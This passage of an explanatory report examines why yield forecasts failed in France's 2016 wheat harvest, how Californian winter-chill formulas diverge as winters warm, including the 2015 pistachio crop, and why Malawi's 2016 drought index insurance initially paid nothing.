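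People can use a flag to decide when to look for other evidence, such as field surveys, which measure the crop directly, or early harvest results, but the flag does not improve the forecast itself. When Gupta and colleagues added the 2012 yields of 20 randomly chosen counties to lasso's training data and gave them extra weight, its predictions for that year improved. Counties picked to cover the full range of vapour pressure deficit helped less than random ones. The researchers chose the number 20 by checking the predictions against the 2012 harvest, so a forecaster would have to choose it without that check.

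## The 2016 French wheat harvest: a combination of weather the forecasts had not seen

France grows more wheat than any other country in the European Union, and about two-thirds of it comes from 27 departments (administrative districts) in the north. In 2016, yields there were 27.7% below their long-term trend, as Ben-Ari, Boé and colleagues (2018) report in *Causes and implications of the unforeseen 2016 extreme yield loss*. Even the least affected department lost 17%. The worst earlier year in the paper's records, which begin with the 1959 harvest, was the drought year of 1976, with an average loss of about 16%.

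Some of the weather broke records, as in the US drought of 2012, but the season was so unusual because a very warm late autumn was followed by a very wet spring. Climate scientists call such a combination a compound event. No public forecasting system predicted the size of the loss, and the best-known one was still forecasting an average crop after the harvest had begun.

### A good season until late May

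French farmers sow winter wheat in autumn and harvest it in July. *The extreme 2016 wheat yield failure in France* (Nóia Júnior, Deswarte and colleagues, 2023) reports that November and December 2015 were about 3 °C warmer than the 2010–2020 average. That December was the warmest in the record in all 27 departments.

At first this seemed to do no harm. The young wheat grew quickly and escaped frost damage, although aphids and rust fungus were present. A cool end to winter slowed its growth, and rain in March and April helped it take up nitrogen. FranceAgriMer's *French Bread Wheat Harvest 2016* (2016), a review by the French state agency for farm products, describes all indicators as very favourable until May.

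May then brought an average of 4.39 mm of rain a day, the most for that month since at least 1959, and June had the least sunlight on record. The cool spring had delayed flowering by a few days, into the worst of the rain. At the research stations that Nóia Júnior and colleagues studied, the wheat flowered during 54 hours of almost unbroken rainfall. In parts of the Paris region, floodwater reached the ears of the wheat.

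Dry weather returned in time for the harvest, but the grain was very light. Buyers measure how heavy grain is by its specific weight, the weight of 100 litres. About 80% of the French crop had reached 76 kg in the five previous years, but FranceAgriMer found that only 25% did in 2016.

### The forecasts from June to August

The European Commission's crop monitoring service, known as MARS, publishes monthly yield forecasts during the growing season. Baruth, van den Berg and Niemeyer (2016) titled the June issue of the *JRC MARS Bulletin* "Fairly good yield outlook for the EU-28", though they called conditions in western Europe less positive. Private analysts were also fairly calm. Reuters' *West Europe set for big wheat crop but French worries persist* (2016), published on 21 June, gives estimates of 36.5 to 38.5 million tonnes for France, against a record 41 million the year before. One analyst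 had heard about fusarium, a fungal disease of the ear, from customers across much of the country but did not know how to quantify it.

USDA's *August 2016 WASDE Lockup Briefing* (2016) reports that in May, good yields were still expected if the rain eased in June. The rain did not ease, but in late July the MARS analysts lowered their French forecast only to 7.23 tonnes per hectare, which they described as average. The grain-market blog Nogger reported that figure on 26 July in *EU Grains Lower On Better Than Feared Yield Estimates* (2016). A day later, its *EU Grains Consolidate Despite More Negative Estimates On France* (2016) carried a private estimate of 5.5 tonnes per hectare.

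The harvest was already under way when the French farm ministry cut its forecast by 1.5 tonnes per hectare in a single step on 5 August (Dow Jones, *Strategie Grains Cuts French Wheat Harvest Forecast*, 2016). The consultancy Agritel issued a slightly lower forecast a few days later (The Western Producer, *French wheat exports to plunge in fallout from poor crop*). MARS cut its French forecast by 11% on 22 August (Nogger, *EU Grains Slip Amidst Lack Of News*, 2016). The final yield was 5.4 tonnes per hectare, the lowest since 1986 (Ben-Ari, 2020, in *Climate Extremes and Their Implications for Impact and Risk Assessment*).

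| Date in 2016 | Forecaster | Yield (tonnes per hectare) | Error against the final 5.4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | French farm ministry | 7.07 | +31% | Dow Jones |
| 26 July | MARS | 7.23 | +34% | Nogger |
| 27 July | CRM AgriCommodities | 5.5 | +2% | Nogger |
| 5 August | French farm ministry | 5.57 | +3% | Dow Jones |
| Second week of August | Agritel | 5.48 | +1% | The Western Producer |
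| 22 August | MARS | about 6.4 | +19% | Nogger |

The last row applies the 11% cut to the July figure. It is less certain than the others because the EU averages the blog gave in July and August do not seem to come from the same series. If it is right, the MARS forecast was still about 0.8 tonnes above the ministry's estimate 17 days after the ministry published it.

The accurate estimates all came after the harvest began, so they reflect what people were finding in the fields and do not show that private forecasters had better models. According to Ben-Ari, the first sign of trouble was a map of yields that farmers had posted on Twitter while harvesting.

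### How MARS makes a forecast

MARS combines a process-based crop model with statistics and human judgement. van der Velde, Baruth and colleagues (2018) describe the procedure in *In-season performance of European Union wheat forecasts during extreme impacts*. The crop model, WOFOST, uses daily data from more than 4,000 weather stations, extended by a ten-day weather forecast, to simulate wheat growth on a grid of 25 km squares. The service averages the results for each country, and an analyst then relates the simulated growth to the country's past yields.

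One method is a regression, in which the forecast is a long-term trend plus an adjustment for this year's simulated crop. The other is a similarity analysis, in which the analyst averages the yields of the past years that most resemble the current one, giving the closest years the most weight. If neither method gives a believable number, the analyst can enter a "custom value" by hand, in effect overriding the models. Colleagues and a supervisor review the result before publication.

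The forecasts work well in ordinary years. Between 1993 and 2015, the final forecasts for French wheat were off by about 3% on average. Across the EU, however, the July forecasts for the worst years were about 10% too high. The service could predict the effects of drought about two months ahead, because WOFOST represents lack of water accurately. The effects of excess rain late in the season were much harder to predict.

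The reason is that one of the regression's standard inputs is the yield WOFOST simulates when a shortage of water is the only limit. In a wet spring the simulated crop has all the water it needs, so this input stays high while the real crop stands in saturated soil.

Similarity analysis, like the decision trees in the 2012 test, cannot forecast a yield below the lowest on record. Its forecast also depends on which years count as similar. Ben-Ari and colleagues found that 2007 and 2012 were the closest years to 2016 in late-autumn temperature and spring rain. In 2007 France had a poor, rain-damaged harvest, which MARS overestimated by more than 10%. But the 2012 yield was the French median for 1993 to 2013. An analyst who averaged the two would have forecast a mildly disappointing crop.

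The remaining option was the custom value. Van der Velde and colleagues count 36 unusually good or bad national harvests since 2006. MARS forecast nine of them to within 5%, three with custom values. In 2016, most experts kept their forecasts for France near average. Ben-Ari and colleagues suggest this may have been because the crop had looked lush at the end of winter and the experts trusted fungicides to control disease.

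In June 2016, the agricultural research centre of Belgium's Walloon region forecast near-normal yields but warned that its models did not account for such exceptional weather (CRA-W, 2016). It added that satellite measures of plant growth often react late. Belgium went on to lose about 24% of its wheat yield.

### What a warm December adds to a wet spring

Ben-Ari and colleagues looked for a formula that would have given a warning. They did not try to predict the yield itself. Instead they calculated the chance of a "severe" loss, more than 10% below the trend, and of an "extreme" loss, more than 15% below it. Their tool was logistic regression, which for a probability p has the form

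ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b·C + c·R + d·C·R + …

C is the number of December days with a high between 0 and 10 °C, and R is rainfall from April to July. The remaining terms include November rain and June night temperatures. The product C·R matters most here because it lets the effect of spring rain depend on how cold December was. Without it, a wet spring would multiply the odds of a loss by the same factor after any winter.

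| December days between 0 and 10 °C | Spring rain | Chance of a severe loss | Odds, p/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | average | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 10 | average | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10 | one standard deviation above average | 0.51 | 1.04 |

A warm December on its own multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A wet spring after that December multiplies them by a further 4.2.

The researchers refitted the formula without the 2016 harvest to see what it would have given for that year. The average chance of an extreme loss was 0.71, compared with a historical frequency of about 0.08. They express this as odds 35 times higher than usual, which sounds more dramatic than the equivalent ratio of probabilities, about 11.

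The estimated chance of a severe loss (more than 10%) was only 0.46, lower than the estimate for an extreme loss (more than 15%). Both estimates cannot be right, since every loss of more than 15% is also a loss of more than 10%. They conflict because the researchers fitted a separate equation for each threshold, and extreme losses are so rare that their equation rests on few cases. The estimates are good evidence that the risk was far above normal, but they don't reliably show how far.

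It is also not a true hindcast, because the researchers left out 2016 when they estimated the coefficients but had chosen the variables with 2016 in the data. Nobody in June 2016 had a reason to single out cool days in December. The rainfall variable also runs to the end of July, when the harvest is already under way. The data cover 27 departments, but neighbouring departments have similar weather, so the evidence for the December effect comes from fewer than 60 separate seasons.

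The statistical link between the warm December and the poor harvest is clearer than the reason for it. Ben-Ari and colleagues suggest that the mild weather let fungi and insects survive in the fields, and that the wet spring then spread disease. They consider this more likely than a lack of vernalization, the exposure to cold that winter wheat needs before it will flower. Most French varieties need only about 40 suitable days, and they had them by the end of winter. Spring wheat, which needs no cold period, also lost about 20%.

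### The causes that the models left out

Five years later, Nóia Júnior and colleagues tested these explanations using data from field trials. ARVALIS, a French crop research institute, had grown 221 wheat varieties at eight stations between 2014 and 2019. At some stations, it had recorded flowering dates, disease, and the number and weight of the grains.

Grain counts and weights help show when the damage happened, because wheat sets its number of grains around flowering and fills them in the following weeks. A crop with few grains usually makes up part of the loss by growing bigger ones, but in 2016 both the number and the weight fell. Yield is the number of grains multiplied by their average weight, so a crop with 30% fewer grains, each 20% lighter, would yield 56% of normal (0.7 × 0.8). The actual yield losses at the eight stations ranged from 15% to 72%.

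The researchers built indices for low light, heavy rain, waterlogging and two groups of diseases, and fitted 1,000 regressions to different selections of plots. They then replaced one 2016 value at a time with the value from another year. When normal sunlight raised the predicted yield, they counted the increase as the loss from low light.

| Cause | Share of the 2016 yield loss | Do yield models usually include it? |
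|---|---|---|
| Low light around flowering | 31% | Yes, simulated growth depends on sunlight |
| Waterlogged soil during grain filling | 26% | No, or poorly |
| Heavy rain on the flowers | 19% | No |
| Leaf diseases | 11% | No |
| Ear blight | 10% | No |
| Unexplained | 3% | |

The shares are less precise than they appear. Each regression used only 16 data points, and because dark days are also rainy, the method can easily attribute damage from low light to rain, or the reverse. A separate simulation supported the estimate for low light. The disease figures come from trials in which the growers had sprayed fungicide, and an unprotected crop would probably have lost more.

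Even so, about two-thirds of the loss had causes that ordinary yield models do not represent. If a normal French yield is 7.4 tonnes per hectare, the loss was 2.0 tonnes, of which low light explains 0.6. A model that perfectly captured the effect of low light, but no other cause of the loss, would have forecast about 6.8 tonnes. That is lower than the July figure from MARS but still a quarter too high.

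Nóia Júnior and colleagues calibrated DSSAT-Nwheat, a widely used process-based model, on one variety in four of the trial years, and it matched the observed yields to within about 6%. They had left out 2016 and 2018 because disease was common in both. When they simulated those two years, the model overestimated the yield in each, so its good fit in the other four years did not show that it would be accurate in a wet year.

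Whether 2016 was an input shift or a relationship shift depended on the model's inputs. It was an input shift for a model that used the whole season's weather, because that combination of conditions was absent from the data. If a model relied mainly on simulated water shortage, 2016 was a relationship shift, because the input had a familiar value, "no shortage", but the yield was far lower than it had previously been at that value. A check for unusual inputs would not have detected this second problem.

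### The arithmetic of rare combinations

If two conditions each occur independently in one year out of ten, they coincide with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or once in a hundred years. A 60-year record then contains 0.6 such years on average. It has about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of containing none, and only a 12% chance of containing at least two, the minimum needed to tell a pattern from an accident.

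Watching for unusual combinations of weather in general does not help much. Ten weather variables, each unusually high one year in ten and unusually low one year in ten, form 45 pairs. Each pair has four extreme combinations, which makes 180. If each combination has a 1% chance of occurring in a given year, an average year has 1.8 of them. Most do not affect the wheat, and the record is too short to show which ones do.

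Correlation between the two variables changes these odds considerably. If both follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.3, the chance that both are in their top tenth in a given year is about 2.2%, and a 60-year record contains 1.3 such years on average. With a correlation of −0.3, the chance drops to 0.3% and the average to 0.2. December temperature and spring rain are months apart, so their correlation may well be weak, but even a modest one in either direction would matter.

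In climate simulations that Ben-Ari and colleagues analysed, the probability of a December with as few cool days as in 2015 rose from about 2% in the 1950s to about 6% in the 2010s as the climate warmed. Spring rain showed no clear trend, and about 7% of springs in the record were at least as wet as in 2016. If the two conditions are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a rough estimate of how often they would occur together.

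| Period | Chance of such a December | Chance of both conditions | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 2% | 0.14% | 700 years |
| 2010s | 6% | 0.42% | 240 years |
| End of the century, strong cuts in emissions | 12% | 0.84% | 120 years |
| About 2070, very high emissions | about 50% | 3.5% | 29 years |

The 50% in the last row represents the researchers' statement that such Decembers become the norm by 2070. Springs also become slightly drier in that scenario, which would lengthen the interval a little. The table shows how a practically impossible combination can become something a farmer experiences once or twice in a career, although only one of its two conditions has become more common.

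The weather could be worse than it was in 2016. In *Simulating compound weather extremes responsible for critical crop failure*, Yiou, Pfleiderer and colleagues (2020) used a weather generator, a program that produces large numbers of artificial but realistic seasons. The warmth of late 2015 was near the limit of what they considered plausible, but they found that springs could be considerably wetter than in 2016.

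### Changes after 2016 and the harvest of 2024

Staff of the Commission's forecasting service took part in most of this research, which produced practical proposals. France already publishes regular bulletins on plant health and on river and groundwater levels, which analysts could use alongside their models. Ben-Ari and colleagues also recommend better data on soil drainage and early yield reports from farmers during the harvest.

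A disease variable need not be complicated. In *Past and future wheat yield losses in France's breadbasket*, Nóia Júnior, Martre and colleagues (2025) use an existing formula that estimates the percentage of plants with ear blight from two numbers, the mean temperature in May (T, in °C) and the rainfall in the week around flowering (R, in mm):

ear blight = 100 · e^z / (1 + e^z), where z = −15.3 + 0.941·T + 0.069·R

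For a May at 13 °C, the index is 16% with 20 mm of rain in that week and 59% with 50 mm. The researchers combined this index with one for leaf diseases and nine for weather, including flooding, in a random forest. It explained about 59% of the variation in yields between 1980 and 2019. That figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers held out one location at a time. Holding out whole years is a harder test, as the results for German wheat showed.

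These are research models, and the monthly forecasts may still not include disease. In 2025, Nóia Júnior and colleagues still described crop disease as relatively overlooked in assessments of farming risk.

France had another very poor harvest in 2024, again after persistent rain. In August the farm ministry put the soft wheat crop at 25.2 million tonnes, 27% below the five-year average, according to Fastmarkets' *French wheat conditions dip to 47% and harvest 98% complete* (2024). The crop was smaller than in 2016, but yield did not necessarily fall as much as production, which also depends on how much land farmers managed to sow.

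In 2024, the official tone was gloomier from the start of summer than it had been in 2016. The June bulletin from JRC (2024), the research centre that runs MARS, was titled "Difficult start to summer lowers yield prospects" and reported too much water in north-eastern France, but its forecast for EU soft wheat was still at the five-year average. JRC's *Below-average yield forecasts for most crops in the EU* (2024) reports that the centre lowered its forecasts for almost all crops in late August, partly because of excessive rain in the north.

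An EU average is a poor measure of whether the French forecast had improved, since a good crop in Spain can hide a bad one in France, as it partly did in June 2016. The clearest warning in 2024 came from a much simpler source, FranceAgriMer's weekly ratings of the state of the crop. In mid-August, FranceAgriMer rated 47% of the soft wheat as good or very good, compared with 76% a year earlier. A rating of the standing crop can reflect disease and waterlogging even when no model includes them, but it does not estimate the yield in tonnes per hectare.

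## Winter chill in Californian orchards: rules that agree until winters warm

Unlike the French wheat forecasters of June 2016, who had no variable for a warm December, fruit growers have long counted winter cold, because many fruit and nut trees flower badly without it. They use formulas without AI to turn hourly temperatures into a running total called winter chill. Totals from the three most common formulas can be converted into one another fairly reliably in cool places, but not in warm ones. California's winters have warmed and its Central Valley has lost much of its fog, so the choice of formula now matters there.

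### Why the trees need cold

Pistachio, cherry, walnut and apple trees go dormant in autumn and stay dormant through a warm week in January. If they didn't, they would open their buds in midwinter and lose them to frost. The buds start growing again only after a certain amount of cold, known as the chilling requirement, and then a certain amount of warmth.

After a winter with too little cold, buds open late and unevenly. Pistachio is particularly vulnerable because male and female flowers grow on separate trees and the wind carries the pollen. Peters, the traditional male variety in California, needs more cold than Kerman, the traditional female, so a warm winter can delay the males until the females have finished flowering. Unpollinated flowers can still produce empty shells, which growers call blanks.

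Growers use chill estimates to choose varieties, time sprays and judge the coming crop. An orchard stays in production for decades, so a variety that suits today's winters may not suit those of 2050. Sprays that break dormancy can make up for some missing cold, but Luedeling, Zhang and Girvetz (2009), in *Climatic Changes Lead to Declining Winter Chill for Fruit and Nut Trees*, explain that these sprays work only in a short period late in dormancy. Spraying too early has no effect, and spraying too late can damage the buds.

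### Three ways to count chill

The oldest rule, chilling hours, was developed for peaches in Georgia, according to *Identification of chilling and heat requirements of cherry trees*. It counts each hour between 0 and 7.2 °C as one and ignores the rest. Many Californian growers instead count all hours below 7.2 °C (45 °F).

The Utah model, published in 1974, gives each hour a weight that depends on its temperature. Warm hours have negative weights, so they reduce the chill total.

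| Temperature | Chilling hours | Utah units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.4 °C | 1 | 0 |
| 1.4 to 2.4 °C | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2.4 to 7.2 °C | 1 | 1 |
| 7.2 to 9.1 °C | 0 | 1 |
| 9.1 to 12.4 °C | 0 | 0.5 |
| 12.4 to 15.9 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 15.9 to 18 °C | 0 | −0.5 |
| Above 18 °C | 0 | −1 |

The Dynamic Model, developed for the warm winters of Israel, has two stages. In the first, cold builds up an intermediate product in the bud, and heat can destroy it. In the second, once there is enough of the product, it turns into a "chill portion" that later heat cannot remove. If x is the amount of the product, then each hour

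x_new = S − (S − x_old) · e^(−k)

S is the level that x approaches at the current temperature, and k sets how fast it gets there. When x reaches 1, the grower counts one portion and x drops back to nearly zero. *A global analysis of the comparability of winter chill models* (Luedeling and Brown, 2010) gives the standard constants. With these, S is about 2.1 and k about 0.023 at 6 °C, so a portion takes 28 hours. At 20 °C, S is only 0.47 and k is 0.21, so if x is above 0.47, it quickly falls towards that level. At a steady temperature above about 13 °C, S is less than 1, so a portion never forms.

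Two invented days show how the rules differ. The cold, foggy day has 10 hours at 6 °C and 14 hours at 8 °C. The warm, clear day has the same 10 hours at 6 °C, then 3 hours at 14 °C, 8 at 20 °C and 3 more at 14 °C.

| | Cold, foggy day | Warm, clear day |
|---|---|---|
| Chilling hours | 10 | 10 |
| Utah units | 10 + 14 = 24 | 10 + 0 − 8 = 2 |
| Chill portions over ten such days | 8 | 0 |

The two days have the same number of chilling hours. In the Dynamic Model, x climbs to about 0.93 by the end of each clear night and falls below 0.6 in the afternoon, so ten clear days in a row produce no portions. A single clear night after several foggy days could still complete a portion, because the product left from the day before counts towards it. The order of warm and cold hours therefore matters in the Dynamic Model, while the other two rules only add up hours.

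### How rules that agree can come apart

Suppose every winter day in a region is foggy, and a researcher finds that a tree there flowers well after 80 of them. The researcher can record the tree's chill requirement as 800 chilling hours, 1,920 Utah units or about 67 portions. All three numbers describe the tree equally well, and the researcher can't find out which rule is right by observing more foggy winters.

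A later winter has 40 foggy days followed by 40 clear ones. The tree gets its 800 chilling hours, but only 1,040 Utah units and about 34 portions. It has had enough cold by the chilling-hours rule, but only about half of what it needs by the other two.

Any two models that give the same result for all the weather in the record will get the same score on every test that uses that record, but their results can still differ for weather where P_old(x) is zero. A few warm winters would help the researcher choose between the chill rules, but more foggy winters would not, because the rules agree on those.

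California's winter of 2013–14 was average to high in chilling hours but low in chill portions, according to *Counting Winter Chill* (Jarvis-Shean, Hasey and Connell, 2017). Walnut trees in Davis leafed out eight days late that spring, as expected after a low-chill winter. In 2014–15 both measures were low, and the walnuts leafed out 11 days late.

### The pistachio crop of 2015

In 2014, California produced 520 million pounds of pistachios, according to the public broadcaster KPBS (2015). The next year's crop was only 274.8 million pounds, as Farm Progress (2016) reported that November. Bearing orchards grew from 221,000 to 233,000 acres, according to figures from the California Department of Pesticide Regulation, so the average yield fell by half, from about 2,350 to 1,180 pounds per acre. (A thousand pounds per acre is about 1,120 kg per hectare.)

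Soon after bloom, observers counted the young nuts and thought the crop could reach 500 to 550 million pounds, according to a February 2016 Farm Progress report. Growers didn't discover that many shells were empty until they cut them open in late June and early July. Empty shells, called blanks, usually make up about 10% of the harvest, but an industry leader told KPBS that they could reach 50% in 2015.

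The winter had been short of cold by the two measures that Californian growers use most. Kallsen (2023), a farm adviser with the University of California, published eight years of records from an orchard in Kern County, at the southern end of the valley, in *Can a Table of Weather Variables from an Experimental Trial*. Kallsen did not calculate Utah units.

| Harvest year | Chilling hours | Chill portions | Winter hours above 18 °C | Hours above 29 °C early in bloom | Bloom | Yield (pounds per acre) |
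|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 549 | 56 | 175 | about 15 | none | 0 |
| 2016 | 1,031 | 64 | 104 | 0 | even | 915 |
| 2017 | 835 | 60 | 106 | 0 | even | 3,293 |
| 2018 | 886 | 57 | 209 | 6 | uneven | 1,137 |
| 2019 | 820 | 66 | 87 | 0 | even | 3,473 |
| 2020 | 934 | 62 | 113 | 0 | even but slow | 3,109 |
| 2021 | 1,092 | 64 | 141 | 5 | uneven | 4,081 |
| 2022 | 970 | 71 | 126 | 12 | uneven | 102 |

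Chilling hours in 2015 were 38% below their eight-year average, but chill portions were only 11% below theirs. Ferguson, in *Dormancy, Bloom, Fertilization and Set of Pistachio Nuts*, gives the requirements as 850 chilling hours for Kerman and 900 for Peters, so both were far short by that measure. In chill portions, the estimated requirements are 54–58 for Kerman and 58–65 for Peters. By that measure, Kerman had roughly enough cold and Peters did not, so the male Peters trees would bloom at a different time from the female Kerman trees.

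Poor overlap would explain the blanks well. There is only about one male tree for every 20 females, according to Growing Produce's *2015*, so a late male leaves many flowers without pollen. But poor overlap cannot explain why the Kerman trees in the Kern County orchard did not flower at all. Kallsen doubts that 56 portions alone could have caused this and suspects that heat made it worse. The orchard had about 15 hours above 29 °C in March 2015, around when the buds should have been opening.

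The case for heat damage is strongest in 2022. That winter had the most chill portions in the record, but the orchard had 12 hours above 29 °C early in bloom and produced almost nothing. The trees had also carried a heavy crop the year before, and pistachios often alternate between heavy and light years. That 2021 crop was the best in the record despite five hours above 29 °C, so heat can't have been decisive every time. Kallsen chose the 29 °C threshold after seeing the damage in 2022, so these eight years can't independently test it.

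Drought is a third possible cause. In AgNet West's *Pistachio Production Lowest Since 2008*, a representative of the processor Setton Pistachio listed it alongside low chill and heat during bloom. It was the fourth year of drought, and some districts received no federal water. But growers had harvested a normal crop in 2014, when the drought was already under way, so drought probably explains less than the other two causes, unless its effects had built up over the years.

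The crop rebounded to 902 million pounds in 2016, after a colder winter. This fits the low-chill explanation but does not prove it, because the trees had also saved energy by carrying so few nuts in 2015.

The years 2017 to 2019 are a better test of the rules themselves. The winter of 2018 was the coldest of the three by chilling hours, but it was the only one with an uneven bloom. It was the warmest by chill portions, which fits the uneven bloom. That year, the north sides of the trees flowered much earlier than the south sides, where the winter sun had warmed the buds.

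### Comparisons across climates

Luedeling and Brown tested whether growers can convert one measure of winter chill into another at a fixed rate. They simulated 100 winters for each of 5,078 weather stations around the world and divided the chilling hours by the chill portions. The median was 14.4 hours per portion. The average was 13.0 in California's Central Valley, 14.8 in Chile and 7.0 in Israel. The ratio was fairly predictable in cool regions but could change over short distances in warm ones.

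The Utah model performed worst in warm climates. Its chill totals were negative in many subtropical regions, which makes no sense as a measure of how much cold trees need. *The importance of chill model selection* (2020) compared 13 models at nine sites in Chile, Tunisia and Germany. The Utah model and three related models gave negative totals for Tunisia, where fruit growing thrives.

The conversion rate can also change over time in the same place. At six Californian weather stations, it fell from 15 hours per portion in 1951 to under 12 in 2008. A variety that needs 50 portions would have needed 750 chilling hours in the 1950s but only about 600 by 2008. A grower whose orchard got 650 hours in 2008 would wrongly reject that variety if they relied on the old figure. For a model whose only input is chilling hours, this is a relationship shift, because the same number of hours now has a different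 effect on the tree.

This error is the opposite of the one in 2018, when chilling hours made a poor winter look normal. Both errors come from the cut-off at 7.2 °C. If a night warms from 6 to 9 °C, the tree still gets useful cold, but those hours drop out of the count. If an afternoon warms from 12 to 20 °C, the tree loses chill, but the count stays the same. Chilling hours can therefore underestimate or overestimate chill, depending on which part of the day warms.

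Projections differ for the same reason. Luedeling, Zhang and Girvetz calculated "safe winter chill", the amount of chill an orchard can expect to exceed in nine winters out of ten. The figures below are for the southern San Joaquin Valley, which includes Kern County, under the highest of their three emissions scenarios.

| Period | Chilling hours | Change since 1950 | Chill portions | Change since 1950 |
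|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 979 | | 67.0 | |
| 2000 | 844 | −14% | 64.3 | −4% |
| 2041–2060 | 649 | −34% | 52.2 | −22% |
| 2080–2099 | 423 | −57% | 37.9 | −43% |

The region was already slightly too warm for Kerman pistachios in 2000 if they need 850 chill hours, but if they need 54–58 chill portions, it still had some cold to spare and falls short only around mid-century. The rules disagree about how soon growers must replace Kerman, but both show a large loss of winter chill. An adviser quoted in Growing Produce's *Climate Change Turning up the Heat on Pistachio Varieties* expects Kerman to become unsuitable for many parts of the valley within 30 to 40 years.

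### The best rule and its limits

The Dynamic Model has the best record in warm climates. In *Validation of winter chill models using historic records of walnut phenology*, Luedeling, Zhang and colleagues (2009) tested four rules on 1,297 observations of Californian walnuts. For each year, they plotted the chill a tree had received so far against the heat still to come before a stage such as leafing out. If a tree needs a fixed amount of chill and then a fixed amount of heat, the curves for all years should cross at one point. They crossed most clearly under the Dynamic Model and the Positive Utah Model, a version of the Utah model that limits the negative totals. *The Dynamic Model Provides the Best Description of the Chill Process* reports a similar result for an Australian pistachio variety, which needed 59 portions of chill.

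The Dynamic Model's advantage may come partly from its development in Israel, where warm days often interrupt the winter cold. Applying it to Californian winters therefore takes less extrapolation than applying a rule developed somewhere cooler. But the model failed for peaches on the tropical island of Réunion, as did the other rules tested there. Its developers intended users to adjust the constants for each species and variety, but few do.

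*Climate Change Affects Winter Chill for Temperate Fruit and Nut Trees* (Luedeling, Girvetz and colleagues, 2011) warns that researchers cannot yet predict yields from chill. Nobody fully understands what happens inside a dormant bud, and humidity and day length may also matter. All three rules use air temperature, but sunlight can make a bud warmer than the air. *Kaolin Clay May be Useful in Increasing Chill Accumulation in Pistachios* (Doll, Beck and Coelho) estimates from a preliminary trial that spraying dormant trees with reflective white clay could add the equivalent of five to seven chill portions in a sunny winter. A chill calculator that uses a nearby weather station would not count this gain.

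Even a perfect measure of winter cold would not account for spring weather. In 2020 the Kern County orchard had enough chill by both measures, but cold rain extended its bloom to 22 days, compared with a typical 16. In May, Kern Pistachio Notes' *Unusual Pistachio Tree Bloom and Leaf Canopy Development in Kern County* (2020) predicted severe losses in some orchards, but this one produced 3,109 pounds per acre.

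Thirty years of yields from three other Kern County orchards do not strongly support either of the usual measures, chilling hours and chill portions. According to the University of California's agricultural division (UC ANR, 2020), yields more closely followed the number of hours between 7.2 and 15.6 °C, a range that chilling hours leave out entirely. This is possibly because such hours are common in foggy winters, when the sun does not heat the buds.

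### Thresholds and the rules in use now

How much chill pistachios need is still uncertain. Fichtner's *Winter Chilling of Pistachio* converts the 900 hours for Peters into about 69 portions, more than Ferguson's 58–65. It also cites yield records in which crops did not fall below average until chill dropped under 57 portions. The thresholds differ partly because they measure different things. Trees produce far more flowers than nuts, so they can flower poorly and still yield a reasonable crop.

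Recent research puts more weight on the warmth that follows the cold. A 2025 apricot study listed in UC Davis' *About Chilling Hours, Units, and Portions* analyses flowering time using both chill and heat, with a separate chilling requirement for each variety. The 2026 review *Genotype- and rootstock-mediated adaptation of fruit trees to climate change* says that chilling requirements are hard to estimate because buds need heat as well as cold. Yet it gives the effective chilling range for most species as 0 to 7 °C, almost the same as in the chilling hours rule.

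Growers can choose between chilling hours, Utah units and chill portions, which UC ANR's *Calculators* page offers side by side. Californian cherry growers had adopted the Dynamic Model by 2009 to time their dormancy-breaking sprays, but UC ANR's guide to chill models describes it as still unfamiliar to many. Jarvis-Shean and colleagues advised walnut growers to follow both chilling hours and chill portions, because a winter like 2013–14 can look normal by one measure while the other points to an uneven spring.

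## Malawi's drought insurance in 2016: a model that assumed the wrong maize

Unlike California's trees, Malawi's maize had changed. Many farmers had switched to a faster-ripening variety, but the drought insurance their government bought for the 2015–16 season was still based on a slower one. The insurer's model estimated that drought had affected about 20,000 people, so the policy paid nothing, while the government and its aid partners counted 6.5 million people in need of food. After a survey of farmers, the insurer changed the model and paid $8.1 million, about eight months later than Malawi had planned for.

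### Insurance that pays on an index

Many crop insurers pay for losses after an inspector checks them in the field. That is hardly practical in Malawi, where more than 80% of people are smallholders with an average of 0.23 hectares, as Reeves (2017) notes in *The wrong model for resilience*, a critical report for the charity ActionAid. Index (or parametric) insurance instead pays when a measurement such as rainfall passes a level set in the contract. The insurer doesn't need to visit any fields, and farmers can't increase the payout by neglecting their crops.

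The weakness of this method is basis risk, the gap between what the index shows and what people lose. A farmer may lose a crop and get nothing, or have a good harvest and get paid. *Basis Risk and Low Demand for Weather Index Insurance* (Kodama, Miura and Sakurai, 2021) describes basis risk as a major obstacle to the use of such insurance.

Malawi had already had a bad experience with basis risk. It had bought contracts for four years that paid according to a drought index averaged over the whole country. Suppose half the country gets 60% of its normal rain and the other half gets 120%. The average is 90%, so a contract that pays only when rainfall is below 80% of normal pays nothing, even though half the country is in drought. According to Reeves, Malawi's contracts never paid out because of this averaging.

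### From satellite rainfall to a payout

Malawi bought its 2015–16 policy from African Risk Capacity, an agency the African Union set up in 2012. The agency sells governments drought insurance through an affiliated company, and they use any payout for food aid and similar relief. Its model, Africa RiskView, is a chain of fairly simple formulas, not a machine-learning system.

The model takes satellite estimates of rainfall for each ten-day period. It assumes that farmers plant in the first period with 20 mm of rain, and it then follows a reference crop until harvest. In each period it compares the water available with the water the crop needs at that stage, and it carries up to 50 mm of any surplus forward in the soil. The result for the season is a crop water index, formally the Water Requirement Satisfaction Index:

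crop water index = 100 × water available to the crop / water the crop needs

An index of 100 means the crop has had all the water it needs. The model compares each district's index with a recent norm. Where the index is low, the model uses data on poverty and vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought has affected, then converts that number into the cost of helping them.

Malawi's policy paid only if the model counted more than 1.39 million people, with a response cost above $58.58 million, or about $42 per person. Reeves calculates that the policy covered about 27% of the cost above that threshold:

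payout = 0.27 × (modelled cost − $58.58 million), up to $30 million

### From the first estimate to the payout

The rains of 2015–16 started late, and long dry spells alternated with short periods of heavy rain. Midway through the season, the model estimated that the drought had affected millions of people. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which the UK government commissioned, gives this estimate as 2 million in one passage and 4 million in another. After several weeks of heavy rain, the estimate fell to about 20,000 people, all in two central districts, although field studies found the worst damage in the south.

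In April 2016 Malawi's president declared a national emergency. That month the Malawian officials working with the insurer refused to sign its end-of-season report because it did not match the ruined crops they had seen. In May the official assessment committee, which includes UN agencies, counted 6.5 million people in need of food. By July the government had put the cost of the response at $395 million.

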